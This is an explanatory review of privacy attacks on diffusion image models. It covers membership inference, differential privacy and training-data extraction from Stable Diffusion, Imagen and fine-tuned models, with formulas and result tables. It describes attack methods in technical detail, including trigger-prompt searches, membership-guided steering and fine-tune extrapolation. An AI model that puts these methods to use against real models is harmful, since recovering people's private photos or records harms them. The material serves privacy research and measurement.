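# Membership inference, data extraction and privacy bounds for diffusion models

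## How diffusion models work and what an attacker can learn from them

A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to remove noise from data. To make something new, it starts from pure noise and denoises it repeatedly until it has produced an image, a piece of audio or a row of a table. Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Imagen are text-to-image diffusion models. Like other neural networks, diffusion models can reveal details of their training data, and research on this problem has centred on two attacks. Data extraction recovers a near-exact copy of a training record the attacker did not have, such as a photograph or a patient's entry in a table. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and decides whether it was in the training set.

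The problem matters in practice because some vendors offer diffusion models as a privacy measure. They propose publishing synthetic images or records in place of real ones, assuming that a model's outputs are new. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) undermined that assumption by recovering training images from Stable Diffusion and Imagen. Theorists have meanwhile worked on proving upper bounds on how much a model, or a set of samples from it, can reveal about any single record.

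### Noising, training and sampling

Training rests on a forward process that involves no learning at all. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, the paper that showed diffusion models could generate high-quality images, take a clean record x₀ and add a little Gaussian noise to it many times over. Each step shrinks the previous version slightly and mixes in fresh noise:

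xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · z

Here z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and βₜ is a small constant. Because a sum of Gaussians is again Gaussian, the steps collapse into one, and a single formula leads straight to any step t. Writing ᾱₜ for the product of the factors (1 − β) up to step t,

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · z

Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with βₜ rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. By the last step, √ᾱₜ has fallen to about 0.006, so almost nothing of the record remains.

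The denoiser is a neural network f that takes xₜ and t as inputs and predicts the noise z. One round of training draws a record, a random t and a random noise vector, mixes them by the formula above, and adjusts the network's weights to lower the squared error of the prediction. The loss over the whole training set is

L = average over x₀, t and z of ‖z − f(xₜ, t)‖²

The training loss is a simplified form of a bound on the likelihood of the data. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights that the bound places on different steps because this improved the images. Predicting the noise z is equivalent to predicting the clean record x₀, since, given xₜ, the mixing formula converts an estimate of either one into an estimate of the other.

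Generation runs the process backwards. The sampler draws pure noise as its starting point and then, for each t from the last step down to the first, computes

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√(1 − βₜ)) · [xₜ − (βₜ/√(1 − ᾱₜ)) · f(xₜ, t)] + sₜ · z

Each pass subtracts a small part of the predicted noise, rescales the result and, except on the last pass, adds a little fresh noise of size sₜ. A single large step would work badly because a heavily noised input could have come from many different images, and the guess with the smallest expected squared error is a blend of them all that resembles none. Small steps give the denoiser progressively cleaner inputs. Later samplers need far fewer steps. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) achieved then-record quality scores on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, with 35 network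 evaluations per image.

This basic model is unconditional, meaning that it turns noise into something that resembles the training data in general. A conditional model also takes another input. In a class-conditional model, this is a label such as "dog". In a text-conditioned model, it is a prompt that a separate language encoder has converted into numbers, and the training data are images with captions. Latent diffusion models first compress each image into a smaller array of numbers, and add and remove noise in that array instead of in the image (described in *Responsible Diffusion*, a survey of safety problems in diffusion models by Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). A decoder then turns the finished array back into an image. The loss is the same squared error, with the compressed array in place of the image and the encoded prompt as an extra input. Stable Diffusion is both latent and text-conditioned,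 and the version that Nasr and colleagues attacked has 890 million parameters and was trained on 160 million images.

### The ideal denoiser

The denoising loss has an exact minimizer, whose form explains why diffusion models pose a privacy problem. Karras and colleagues derive it under a simpler noising convention, x = y + σz, where y is the record and σ is the noise level. This convention keeps the record at its original scale, and rescaling converts it to the one above. Here, the denoiser D predicts the clean record directly, and its loss is ‖D(x; σ) − y‖², averaged over records and noise.

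Suppose that the training set consists of n records, y₁ to yₙ, and let D be any function whatever. Fix a noisy input x. Each of the n records could have produced it, but yᵢ could do so only if the noise happened to equal the difference x − yᵢ. The Gaussian density of that event is proportional to

gᵢ = exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Up to a constant, then, the loss at x is the sum over all records of gᵢ · ‖D(x; σ) − yᵢ‖². Since D can take any value at x without affecting its values elsewhere, minimizing the total loss means minimizing this sum separately at every x. The sum is quadratic in D(x; σ), so it has a single minimum, where its derivative vanishes: Σ gᵢ · (D(x; σ) − yᵢ) = 0. Solving for D gives

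D(x; σ) = Σ wᵢ yᵢ, with wᵢ = gᵢ / (g₁ + … + gₙ)

This is the ideal denoiser, a weighted average of the training records. The weights form a softmax (exponentials divided by their sum), so they are positive and add up to one, and they fall off steeply with distance from the noisy input x. Each weight is the probability that record i was the source of x if all records were equally likely beforehand. As σ grows, the weights even out and the output approaches the mean of the dataset. As σ shrinks, the weight concentrates on the records closest to x. *DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026), a paper on membership inference, derives the same formula for networks that predict noise and proves that in the limit of zero noise it becomes a nearest-neighbour lookup, with all the weight on the closest record.

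The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) works out the formula for a dataset of two numbers, −1 and +1, where it reduces to D(x; σ) = tanh(x/σ²). For a noisy input of 0.5 at noise level 1, the record +1 has a weight of 0.73 and −1 has a weight of 0.27, so the formula gives about 0.46, which matches neither record. For the same input at noise level 0.2, +1 outweighs −1 by about 70 billion to one, and the formula gives almost exactly 1.

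A sampler built on this denoiser ends on one of the two points. Buchanan and colleagues give a rule that adds no fresh noise: when the noise level drops from σ to σ′, the new value is σ′/σ times the current value plus (1 − σ′/σ) times the denoiser's output. A sampler that starts at 0.5 with noise level 1 moves to 0.48 at noise level 0.6, where the denoiser outputs 0.87. It then moves to 0.74 at noise level 0.2, where the denoiser outputs 1 to many decimal places. The last move, to zero noise, replaces the current value with that output, so the sampler returns 1.

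The same thing happens with a training set of any size. As the number of sampling steps grows, the distribution of outputs converges to a uniform distribution over the training records. A model that minimized its training loss perfectly could only reproduce those records, and Buchanan and colleagues remark that it would be little more interesting than a database of them. Real networks can generate new outputs because they differ from the ideal denoiser.

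A single record can also strongly affect the denoiser itself, before any sampling. Removing +1 from the two-point dataset makes the ideal denoiser return −1 for every input at every noise level. An attacker who knew that −1 was in the training set could therefore determine whether +1 was too with one query at 0.5 and low noise.

### What attackers want and what they can reach

Nasr and colleagues rank three aims that an attacker may have. The most ambitious is extraction, where the attacker has no copy of the training image and tries to produce a nearly identical one. In reconstruction, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as part of a photograph, and wants the rest. With tabular data, this would mean inferring a patient's diagnosis from their age and postcode. *SoK*, a systematic comparison of privacy definitions in machine learning by Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), calls this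 attribute inference. Membership inference is the least demanding aim, since the attacker holds the whole record and wants to know only whether it was in the training data. It is also a step in extraction, because an attacker who generates images in bulk has to pick out the copies, and Nasr and colleagues do this with a form of membership test.

What an attacker can do depends on how much of the model is exposed. With black-box access, the attacker sees only outputs. In a text-to-image service, the attacker can choose any prompt but cannot control the random noise from which generation starts. Wei and colleagues call black-box access the most difficult and most realistic setting. With gray-box access, the attacker can also submit any noisy input and a noise level to the denoiser and see its prediction, but cannot see the weights or gradients. Do and Alabi count each prediction as one query,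 so an attacker who submits ten versions of a photograph, each with different noise added, uses ten queries. White-box access gives the attacker the whole model, including its weights and architecture. Anyone who downloads an openly released model has this access, and Salem and colleagues point out that an attacker who manages to copy a hosted model through queries gains it too.

Researchers define these categories differently. Nasr and colleagues recognise only black-box and white-box attackers and count the ability to denoise arbitrary images as white-box. Salem and colleagues, writing about machine learning in general, use gray-box for any partial knowledge of a model, such as its architecture or training settings. Some attacks labelled "white-box" may therefore need only queries to the denoiser.

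Attackers may also have knowledge from outside the model. Nasr and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that someone attacking a text-conditioned model knows the captions of some training images. Many membership attacks need extra data that resemble the training set. The attacker uses these data to train shadow models and, knowing which examples each one was trained on, studies how a model behaves differently on members and non-members.

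### The membership game and how to score it

Researchers measure membership inference with a game in the style of cryptography. In the version from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), a challenger samples a training set from a population, trains a model on it and tosses a fair coin. Depending on the result, the challenger gives the attacker either a random record from the training set or a record from the same population that is not in the training set. The attacker then uses whatever access the setting allows to guess which way the coin fell.

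When the record is chosen at random, the game measures average risk. Salem and colleagues distinguish this from two variants. In one, the record is fixed in advance, so the game measures the risk to one particular person. In the other, the attacker chooses the record, so the game measures the worst case. Results may differ considerably between versions, because outliers can face a much higher risk than typical members of the dataset. Similarly, some formal bounds cover every possible record, while others cover only one fixed record in one fixed dataset.

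Most attacks compute a score for the record, for instance the model's loss on it, and answer "member" when the score passes a threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members for which the attack correctly answers "member". The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members for which it wrongly does so. Moving the threshold raises or lowers both and traces out a curve, the ROC curve. Three summaries of that curve are common:

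- Accuracy, or attack success rate, is the share of correct answers when members and non-members are equally numerous. Random guessing gives 50%.
- AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen member has a more member-like score than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing again gives 50%.
- TPR at 1% FPR is the share of members that the attack finds while wrongly accusing at most 1% of non-members. Random guessing gives 1%.

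Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack's success is a useful measure of privacy risk only at a low false-positive rate. They compare two hypothetical attacks, each with an accuracy of 50.05%. The first identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, so it completely exposes some people. The second is right 50.05% of the time for any given user, which makes it useless.

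Their real example is a CIFAR-10 image classifier, which they attacked with the simplest method, labelling a record a member when its loss is low. The attack's overall accuracy was 60%. But among the 1% of records with the lowest loss, where its membership predictions should be most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time, and at an FPR of 0.1% its TPR was zero. Among the 1% with the highest loss, every record was a non-member. The attack could therefore identify some non-members with confidence, but not members. Average accuracy hides this difference, and it can mislead in the same way for attacks on diffusion models.

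In practice, members also rarely make up half of an attacker's candidates, as they do on average in the game. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 candidates are members. An attack with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40% flags 60 members and 3,960 non-members, so nearly all its positives are false. An attack with a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 0.1% is only 55% accurate in the game, but here it flags 10 members and about 10 non-members, so about half its positives are correct.

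Membership inference can harm a person even when the attacker already holds their record, because belonging to the dataset can reveal something private. If a hospital trains a model on the clinical records of patients with one infectious disease, then, as Salem and colleagues observe, a successful attack reveals that a particular person was infected. The attacker's record might be an ordinary scan that mentions no diagnosis. Do and Alabi trace this type of inference to genetics, where Homer and colleagues showed how to detect a person's presence in a pooled DNA sample by comparing that person's genotype with the average frequencies in the pool.

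Membership usually reveals much less about a person when the model was trained on data from across the public web. For these models, the people who want to test membership are often those whose data may have been used. An artist may want evidence that a developer used a certain picture, and a person who has asked for their data to be deleted may want to check that the model no longer reflects it. Such claims need a low false-positive rate as much as an attack on a hospital's model does.

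### Differential privacy

An attack that succeeds proves that a model leaks. An attack that fails proves little, since somebody may find a better one. A guarantee against all attacks has to come from mathematics, and the standard form for it is differential privacy. Call two datasets neighbouring if one of them equals the other plus a single record. Let M be a randomized procedure that takes a dataset and returns an output, which could be a trained model or a batch of samples. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets X and X′, in either order, and every set S of possible outputs,

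Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between an outcome's probabilities with and without one record, and δ (delta) allows a small added difference. With δ at zero and ε at 0.1, adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11%. If ε is 8 instead, the probability can rise by a factor of nearly 3,000.

Salem and colleagues recast the definition as a game in which the attacker picks two neighbouring datasets and has to tell which of them the challenger used. The attacker knows every record and is unsure only whether one of them was included, so the guarantee covers the worst case. If S is the set of outputs on which the attacker answers "member", the definition implies that the TPR cannot exceed e^ε · FPR + δ.

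A diffusion model with the ideal denoiser is far from satisfying (ε, δ)-differential privacy. It generates +1 half the time when the dataset is {−1, +1} and never when the dataset is {−1}, so if even one sample is released, δ must be at least one half, however large ε is.

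## Extracting training images from diffusion models

An extraction attack succeeds when it produces a copy of a training record, so the number of successes depends on how researchers define a copy. For text, they can require every character to match. A generated image almost never matches a training image pixel for pixel, even when a viewer could not tell the two apart, so for images researchers need a measure of similarity and a cut-off.

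### What counts as a copy

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues adapted their definition from earlier work on language models. They call a training image x (ℓ, δ)-extractable if some efficient algorithm, which does not receive x as an input, can use the model to produce an image x̂ with ℓ(x, x̂) ≤ δ. Here ℓ is a distance between images and δ is the cut-off. Their standard distance is the root of the mean squared difference between pixel values,

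ℓ₂(a, b) = √(Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d)

where d is the number of pixel values in an image. The scale runs from 0 to 1. Saving a picture as a JPEG at quality level 50 moves it by about 0.02 on average, and for Stable Diffusion the cut-off was 0.15.

The definition has to exclude algorithms that have access to x, because an attacker who already had x could search for a numerical input that makes the model generate something close to it. Such searches also work on images outside the training set, so their success is not evidence of memorization.

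A second definition accounts for how often an image occurs in the training data. An image is (k, ℓ, δ)-eidetically memorized if it is extractable and at most k training images lie within distance δ of it. A small k means that the model can reproduce an image that occurs only a few times in its training data, which is the more worrying case for privacy. A large k may describe a logo that appears on thousands of web pages, though copying that logo could still infringe copyright.

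A fixed cut-off fails on CIFAR-10, whose images are tiny. When Carlini, Hayes and colleagues set it at a strict 0.05, nearly all the "copies" were blue skies or green landscapes, because any two blue skies are close. One generated sky lay 0.06 from its nearest training image, but many other training images were about as near. A true copy of another image lay slightly further from its original, at 0.07, while almost every other training image was more than 0.2 away. They therefore switched to an adaptive distance:

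ℓ(x̂, x) = ℓ₂(x̂, x) / (α · average ℓ₂ distance from x̂ to its n nearest training images)

with α = 0.5 and n = 50. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MGE*, a paper on a later attack, use the same formula and accept a CIFAR-10 match when the result is below 0.9. The generated image must then be less than 45% as far from its closest training image as it is from its 50 closest on average. One side effect is that the adaptive distance would miss an image with 50 near-duplicates in the training set, since all of its closest neighbours would be equally near.

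Given the prompt "A Photograph of Barack Obama", Stable Diffusion produces a recognizable face, but even the four nearest training images are more than 0.3 away. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues do not count this as memorization because the picture does not reproduce a particular photograph. They accept that new pictures of a recognizable person could still harm that person's privacy, a harm that counts of extracted images do not include.

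Template copies are harder to classify because, although they are clearly copies, the copied part appears in many training images. For example, online shops often publish the same photograph of a furnished room many times, changing only the colour of the carpet. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) shows that Stable Diffusion reproduces the room but varies the carpet. Comparing all the pixels can miss such a copy, so Webster masks the part that varies and compares the rest.

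Models also copy parts of images. Webster often saw fragments of training images pasted into new positions, and whole images reproduced with a slightly different crop. The masked comparison misses both, even where the copying is obvious to the eye, so published counts are probably too low. Several later papers replace pixel distance with the SSCD score, the output of a neural network trained to detect copied images. Hong, Oh and Sung (2024), whose *MemBench* is a collection of prompts that trigger copies, caution that this score also rises when two images merely share a subject.

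### Stable Diffusion and Imagen

Carlini, Hayes and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion 1.4 with black-box access and knowledge of its training captions. They expected the model to memorize images that occurred many times in its training data, so they looked for those first. They used CLIP, a network that converts similar images into similar lists of 512 numbers, and compared these lists because comparing every pair of the 160 million full-size images would have taken far too much computation. They found 350,000 heavily duplicated images and used their captions as prompts.

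Carlini, Hayes and colleagues generated 500 images for each prompt, or 175 million in all, using a fast sampler setting that takes fewer and larger denoising steps. They then identified likely copies without looking at the training set. A prompt normally yields a different picture each time because generation starts from different noise, so if many of the 500 outputs are nearly identical, the model is probably reproducing a memorized image. The researchers linked every pair of near-identical outputs and searched for cliques, groups in which every output is linked to every other, counting a clique of at least 10 as a detection. Since two unrelated pictures with the same grey background can be close overall, they divided each image into 16 tiles and measured the distance between two images by their worst-matching pair of corresponding tiles.

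Carlini, Hayes and colleagues then checked the results against the training images, which they had not consulted until this point. By the distance threshold, they had extracted 94 training images. They found 13 more by inspecting the 1,000 highest-ranked outputs by eye, for a total of 107. (Their preprint gave the total as 109, an error that the published version corrects but some later papers repeat.) The detection step could identify 50 memorized images with no false positives. One of the extracted images is a portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, which the model reproduces at a distance of 0.031 when the prompt is only her name. A recognizable person was the main subject of 58% of the extracted images, while 17% were products for sale and 14% were logos or posters. About 35% carried an explicit copyright notice that does not permit free reuse.

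The attack succeeded on 0.03% of the prompts, even though it tried only those most likely to work. Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, as expected from a search that started with duplicates. The experiment also used the public training set to choose its prompts. An outsider attacking a model with private training data would have to guess the captions, which Carlini, Hayes and colleagues think is feasible where captions follow a common format, as they may for annotated medical scans. However, the attack never tried the vast majority of the training captions, so 107 is a minimum for the number of images that could be extracted.

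Carlini, Hayes and colleagues extracted 23 training images from Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, by trying its 1,000 most-duplicated prompts. This is about 75 times the rate for Stable Diffusion, but the comparison is uneven because the Stable Diffusion figure averages over 350,000 prompts, including many that were duplicated much less.

Carlini, Hayes and colleagues also looked for memorized images that had no duplicates. They used CLIP to measure how far each training image lies from its 1,000 nearest neighbours, then tried to extract the most isolated ones. Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 most isolated images, all without duplicates in its training set. This shows that a large model can memorize an image that appears only once in its training set. On Stable Diffusion, 10,000 attempts extracted no images. The researchers attribute the difference to Imagen's greater capacity,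 longer training and smaller dataset, but they did not vary these factors separately on models of that size.

### Small models, hidden halves and GANs

Training a large model costs millions of dollars, so Carlini, Hayes and colleagues ran controlled experiments on CIFAR-10. They trained 16 unconditional models, each on a random half of the 50,000 images, and generated 65,536 images from each. These roughly one million samples included copies of 1,280 different training images, 2.5% of the dataset. They found the copies by searching the training set directly, so the experiment measures what the models can reproduce and is not a realistic attack. The total also combines results from 16 models, whereas two publicly available models, each trained on the whole dataset, produced 301 and 232 copies per million samples.

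These last two figures come from a comparison with generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models. In a GAN, one network, the generator, turns noise into an image in a single pass, while a second, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator learns only from the discriminator's feedback and never receives a training image as input, whereas a diffusion model's denoiser learns by reconstructing training images. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues drew a million samples from each of seven published CIFAR-10 models. The table includes the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of image quality (lower is better).

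| Model | Type | Training images extracted | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-DDPM | Diffusion | 301 | 2.9 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 232 | 3.2 |
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 150 | 2.9 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 57 | 4.6 |
| E2GAN | GAN | 95 | 11.3 |
| NDA | GAN | 70 | 12.6 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 49 | 13.0 |

At equal quality, the better diffusion model leaked twice as many images as the best GAN, and membership inference also worked better on diffusion models. However, this evidence is limited because it comes from only two diffusion models and one small dataset. Image quality and leakage are also only weakly related. E2GAN produces much worse images than DiffBigGAN but leaked more of its training data.

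Diffusion models and GANs also tend to memorize the same images. The 1,280 images extracted from the diffusion models and the 361 extracted from a StyleGAN had 244 in common, compared with about 10 expected by chance. Some images must therefore be easier to memorize than others, whatever the type of model.

An attacker who already has part of an image can do better than one who starts from nothing. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues tested this with inpainting, hiding the left half of a CIFAR-10 image and having the model fill it in 5,000 times. They scored each completed image by the target model's loss on it, divided by the loss of a shadow model that had never seen the original, and kept the ten best. They did this for 100 images, using both models trained on the image and models trained without it. The models trained without it are an essential control, because any good model can plausibly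 fill in half of an image it has never seen. Reconstructions were substantially closer to the original when the image had been in the training set. The attack requires white-box access, a shadow model and half of the image.

### Finding the prompts that trigger copies

Diffusion models can also copy training images without a deliberate attack. Sharma and Martiniani (2026) recount in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* that Somepalli and colleagues compared generated images with training images in 2022 and showed that Stable Diffusion directly replicates some of its training content. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues describe that work as mainly a study of semantic similarity, a broader notion than near-exact copying. In a follow-up, Somepalli and colleagues found that text conditioning mattered about as much as duplication, and that unconditional models copied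 much less often. Because a caption can lead a model to reproduce a memorized image, it is worth looking for a way to find such captions with little compute.

Webster found one by cutting generation to a single step. For most captions, the denoiser's first guess from pure noise is a blur, because many different images could fit the caption. For a memorized caption, the first guess is already a sharp picture. The ideal denoiser shows why this can happen: if a caption belongs to one training image and no other, the weighted average contains only that image, whatever the noise level. Webster's first score measures how much the denoiser changes its noisy input when given the caption,

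score(c) = ‖σz − D(σz, c)‖²

where c is the caption, z is random noise and σ is the starting noise level. A high score points to memorization. Webster calls this attack white-box, but gray-box access is enough.

Webster's second score uses finished images from a service that lets users set the number of steps, as Midjourney did. Webster generates one-step images from four noise starts, traces the edges in each and counts those that recur, since blurs have no consistent edges. Each caption requires four runs of the network, while generating 500 full images would require at least 8,000. On Stable Diffusion 1, Webster first scored the captions of the 2 million most-duplicated images with the denoiser-based method and applied the edge test to the best 30,000, so that run was not truly black-box. The attack found about as many exact copies as the one by Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, and it also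 found template copies, which their method is not designed to detect.

Both approaches start from the captions of training images. Hong and colleagues instead searched for prompts without using captions. They scored each prompt by how much the denoiser's first noise prediction differs from its prediction with an empty prompt, since a large difference suggests memorization. The search starts from a sentence of blanks. In each round, it picks a position at random, uses the language model BERT to propose words that fit there, and chooses one with a probability that rises steeply with the score. After many rounds, the sentence is likely to trigger a copy. Hong and colleagues then generated 100 images from it, required at least 20 to cluster together, looked for the original with a reverse image search, and checked the match by eye. Finding each memorized image took about two hours on one A100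 processor. They also searched for variants of known trigger prompts, including Webster's, by using them as starting points.

The next table gives the results for large models. The three middle columns are Webster's counts. "Other image" means that a caption produced a copy of a training image it was not paired with. Hong and colleagues count all images with the same layout as one.

| Model | Exact copies | Template copies | Other image | Distinct images in MemBench |
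|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 71 | 45 | 37 | 151 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 4 | 21 | 0 | 55 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 2 | 15 | 0 | 51 |
| Midjourney v4 | 2 | 8 | 5 | – |
| Openjourney | 73 | 29 | 14 | – |
| Realistic Vision | 90 | 32 | 15 | 148 |

The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 removed duplicates before training. The resulting model produced almost no exact copies (Webster reports none in the text but lists four in the results), though it still produced template copies. Openjourney and Realistic Vision, which are versions of Stable Diffusion 1 trained further on new images, still reproduce images from the original training data. Webster tested DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney only with prompts that had scored highly on Stable Diffusion 1, so the low counts do not show that these models memorize little. Hong and colleagues later found 51 distinct memorized images in DeepFloyd IF.

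Their method of checking has its own weakness. LAION, the web collection on which Stable Diffusion was trained, had become inaccessible, so they used the whole web as a substitute. A match shows that a picture exists online, which is slightly weaker evidence than finding it in the training set. Using the web did let them identify shirts and rugs that shops were still selling.

### Steering the sampler toward memorized images

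An unconditional model takes no prompt, so an attacker needs another way to direct it. As Sharma and Martiniani describe it, SIDE, an attack by Chen and colleagues, generates many images from the target model, clusters similar ones and uses the cluster labels in place of prompts. A separately trained classifier, or a light fine-tuning of the model, then steers generation toward one cluster at a time. The labels are based on similarity between images and don't indicate whether an image was in the training data.

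Mei and colleagues steer by membership itself. Their attack, membership-guided extraction (MGE), uses a membership score R that tends to be lower for training images and turns it into a smooth estimate of the probability of membership,

p = 1 / (1 + exp((R − τ)/φ))

where τ is the threshold of the membership test and φ sets how sharply p changes around it. During generation, the attack forms a one-step guess of the finished image, computes p for that guess and finds the change to the noisy image that would raise log p fastest. Calling that gradient g, it replaces the denoiser's noise prediction with

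f(xₜ, t) − s · √(1 − ᾱₜ) · g

where s sets the strength of the steering. Mei and colleagues apply this only at selected steps in the middle of the process. At first, the method often produced poor images that merely fooled the membership score. Averaging the steering signal over four randomly altered versions of each guess, for instance with shifted colours or a patch cut out, raised the number of training images extracted from a CIFAR-10 model from 18 to 141.

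Mei and colleagues compared MGE with Carlini, Hayes and colleagues' generate-and-filter approach, which generates images first and filters them afterwards. With 131,072 generated images per model, MGE extracted 141 images against 55 for generate-and-filter on CIFAR-10, 358 against 129 on CIFAR-100, and 163 against 41 on Tiny-ImageNet. When Mei and colleagues reran SIDE on CIFAR-10, it extracted 96. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the 500 most-duplicated prompts with 500 images each, MGE extracted 27 images and generate-and-filter extracted 7. Memorization was so weak on FFHQ (faces) and AFHQv2 (animals) that they relaxed the threshold for a match from 0.9 to 1.3, so those counts are not comparable with the others.

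The CIFAR-10 result depends heavily on MGE's settings. MGE extracted the headline 141 images with the steering strength s at 70, but only 70 images at s = 60 and 58 at s = 80, which barely beats generate-and-filter. Changing the number of altered versions or of parallel samples also cut the count by about half or more. Steering does help, since turning it off and leaving everything else in place reduced the count to 6. The CIFAR-100 result is steadier, with 346 to 358 images over three random seeds.

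MGE normally needs white-box access to compute the gradient. Mei and colleagues also estimated the gradient by querying the model at slightly shifted inputs, and this version kept 118 of the 141 images. Gray-box access would be enough for this version, but an image-generation service that returns only finished pictures would not.

Sharma and Martiniani's cyclic denoising takes any starting image, adds a controlled amount of noise, denoises the result completely and repeats the cycle up to 10,000 times. It uses no membership score or captions. The idea comes from the physics of disordered solids, which settle into stable arrangements under repeated shaking. Similarly, the image changes over the cycles until it reaches one that the model restores each time. The method treats an image as possibly memorized when the outputs stay nearly identical for many cycles.

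The amount of noise determines which images appear. With little noise, Stable Diffusion 1.4 settles on blank frames or stripes. Moderate noise leads to logos and "image unavailable" placeholders from websites, and heavy noise leads to product photographs and furnished rooms. One run started from an unrelated photograph, reached an image of a room with a yellow chair, kept producing it for more than 2,000 cycles and then switched to a room with a white couch. Reverse image search found both rooms on shopping sites, and Somepalli and colleagues had earlier traced the same two scenes to duplicated training images. On a CIFAR-10 model, the method settled on an image of a car that Carlini, Hayes and colleagues had already extracted from their own models.

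To test whether such stability indicates memorization, Sharma and Martiniani steered the model to known memorized images with their prompts, then removed the prompt and continued for 1,000 cycles. For the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, four of five runs stayed on the image. For "Abbey Road album cover", a guessed prompt that produced only a loose imitation, all five drifted away within a few cycles. But two other known memorized images also failed to last in any of their five runs. A search that relies on stability could easily miss such images, and Sharma and Martiniani give neither a total count nor an estimate of the share of memorized images their method finds. The method requires control over the noising and denoising steps, which anyone who has downloaded the model has.

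### Personalized models

The training sets discussed so far range from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of images. Many people also fine-tune a released model on a handful of images to teach it one person's face or one artist's style, then publish the result on sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai. With so few images, each one has a large influence on the fine-tuned model. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2025) presents an attack that uses both the original and fine-tuned models, which an attacker can usually download.

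They assume that fine-tuning moves the model part of the way from its original distribution p toward the distribution q of the new images, so that the new distribution p′ is proportional to p^(1−λ) · q^λ, with λ between 0 and 1. Taking logarithms turns this product into a weighted sum, which the attacker can solve for q. Because a denoiser's noise prediction is proportional to the gradient of the log density, the same arithmetic applies to the predictions. If f is the original denoiser and f′ the fine-tuned one, the prediction for q is

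f′ + (w − 1) · (f′ − f), with w = 1/λ

The attacker thus continues in the direction fine-tuning moved the model. With w = 3, the attacker's prediction is three times as far from the original prediction as the fine-tuned model's is. A variant of the formula uses the training caption. Wu and colleagues assume the attacker knows this caption, but they also show how to recover part of it from the changed weights. They then generate 50 images for every training image, group them by similarity and output the most central image of each group.

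They tested two common fine-tuning methods. DreamBooth adjusts most of the model's weights, while LoRA trains small added layers and leaves the rest unchanged. The table gives the share of training images recovered at a strict SSCD threshold of 0.7 and, in brackets, at a looser 0.6. The last column gives results for the best simpler method, which uses only the fine-tuned model.

| Training images | Fine-tuning | Wu and colleagues | Fine-tuned model alone |
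|---|---|---|---|
| 10 paintings by one artist | DreamBooth | 6% (22%) | 3% (11%) |
| 10 paintings by one artist | LoRA | 1% (5%) | 0% (1%) |
| 4 to 6 photographs of one object | DreamBooth | 25% (45%) | 15% (36%) |
| 4 to 6 photographs of one object | LoRA | 4% (18%) | 1% (5%) |
| Real models from Hugging Face | DreamBooth | 13% (38%) | 4% (20%) |
| Real models from Hugging Face | LoRA | 2% (11%) | 0% (4%) |

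Wu and colleagues summarize their success rate as about 20%, which fits the looser threshold better than the strict one. Even the strict figures far exceed the 0.03% of prompts that worked on Stable Diffusion itself, though the two measure different things. The Hugging Face rows cover only ten models, chosen because their owners had published the training images, so the results could be checked. Success falls as the number of training images grows. The attack also recovered 25% of the paintings by four artists, at the looser threshold, from a fine-tuned SDXL, a larger 2023 version of Stable Diffusion.

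### What is known about current large models

Most of the evidence on large models comes from a few that are now old. Stable Diffusion 1, released in 2022, is by far the best studied because its weights are open and its training data were public. Even the two attacks from 2026 use versions 1.4 and 1.5. None of the counts here comes from a base model first released after 2023, although Hong and colleagues also ran their prompt search on Stable Diffusion 3, released in 2024.

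Closed commercial systems are harder to assess. Webster tested Midjourney v4 with about 100 prompts entered by hand, and Hong and colleagues mention prompts containing the word "Afghan" that made Midjourney reproduce the famous copyrighted photograph of an Afghan girl. These cases show that a commercial service has returned copies to ordinary users, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens and none about the systems that have since replaced it. Most of the newer attacks cannot be tried on such services because they require control over the noise or the denoising steps. Outsiders also cannot compare the outputs with a secret training set, so they can confirm a copy only if the original is online. Such a model could therefore output a private photograph or a hospital scan that only its owner would be able to recognize.

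## Why diffusion models memorize and what reduces it

A sampler built on the ideal denoiser, which minimizes the training loss exactly, can only return training images. Yet large models mostly generate new images, and even the prompts that Carlini, Hayes and colleagues thought most likely to trigger copies in Stable Diffusion rarely produced any. Trained networks must therefore stop short of the exact minimum. Researchers have looked for the reason in the network's size, architecture and length of training.

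Most of these experiments count a generated image as memorized if its nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. The memorization rate is the share of generated images that pass this test, whereas an extraction count is the number of different training images copied. A rate of zero in a few hundred samples does not rule out rare copies. The test also misses copies of any image that has a near-duplicate in the training set, because the two nearest images are then about equally far away.

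### Data, capacity and architecture

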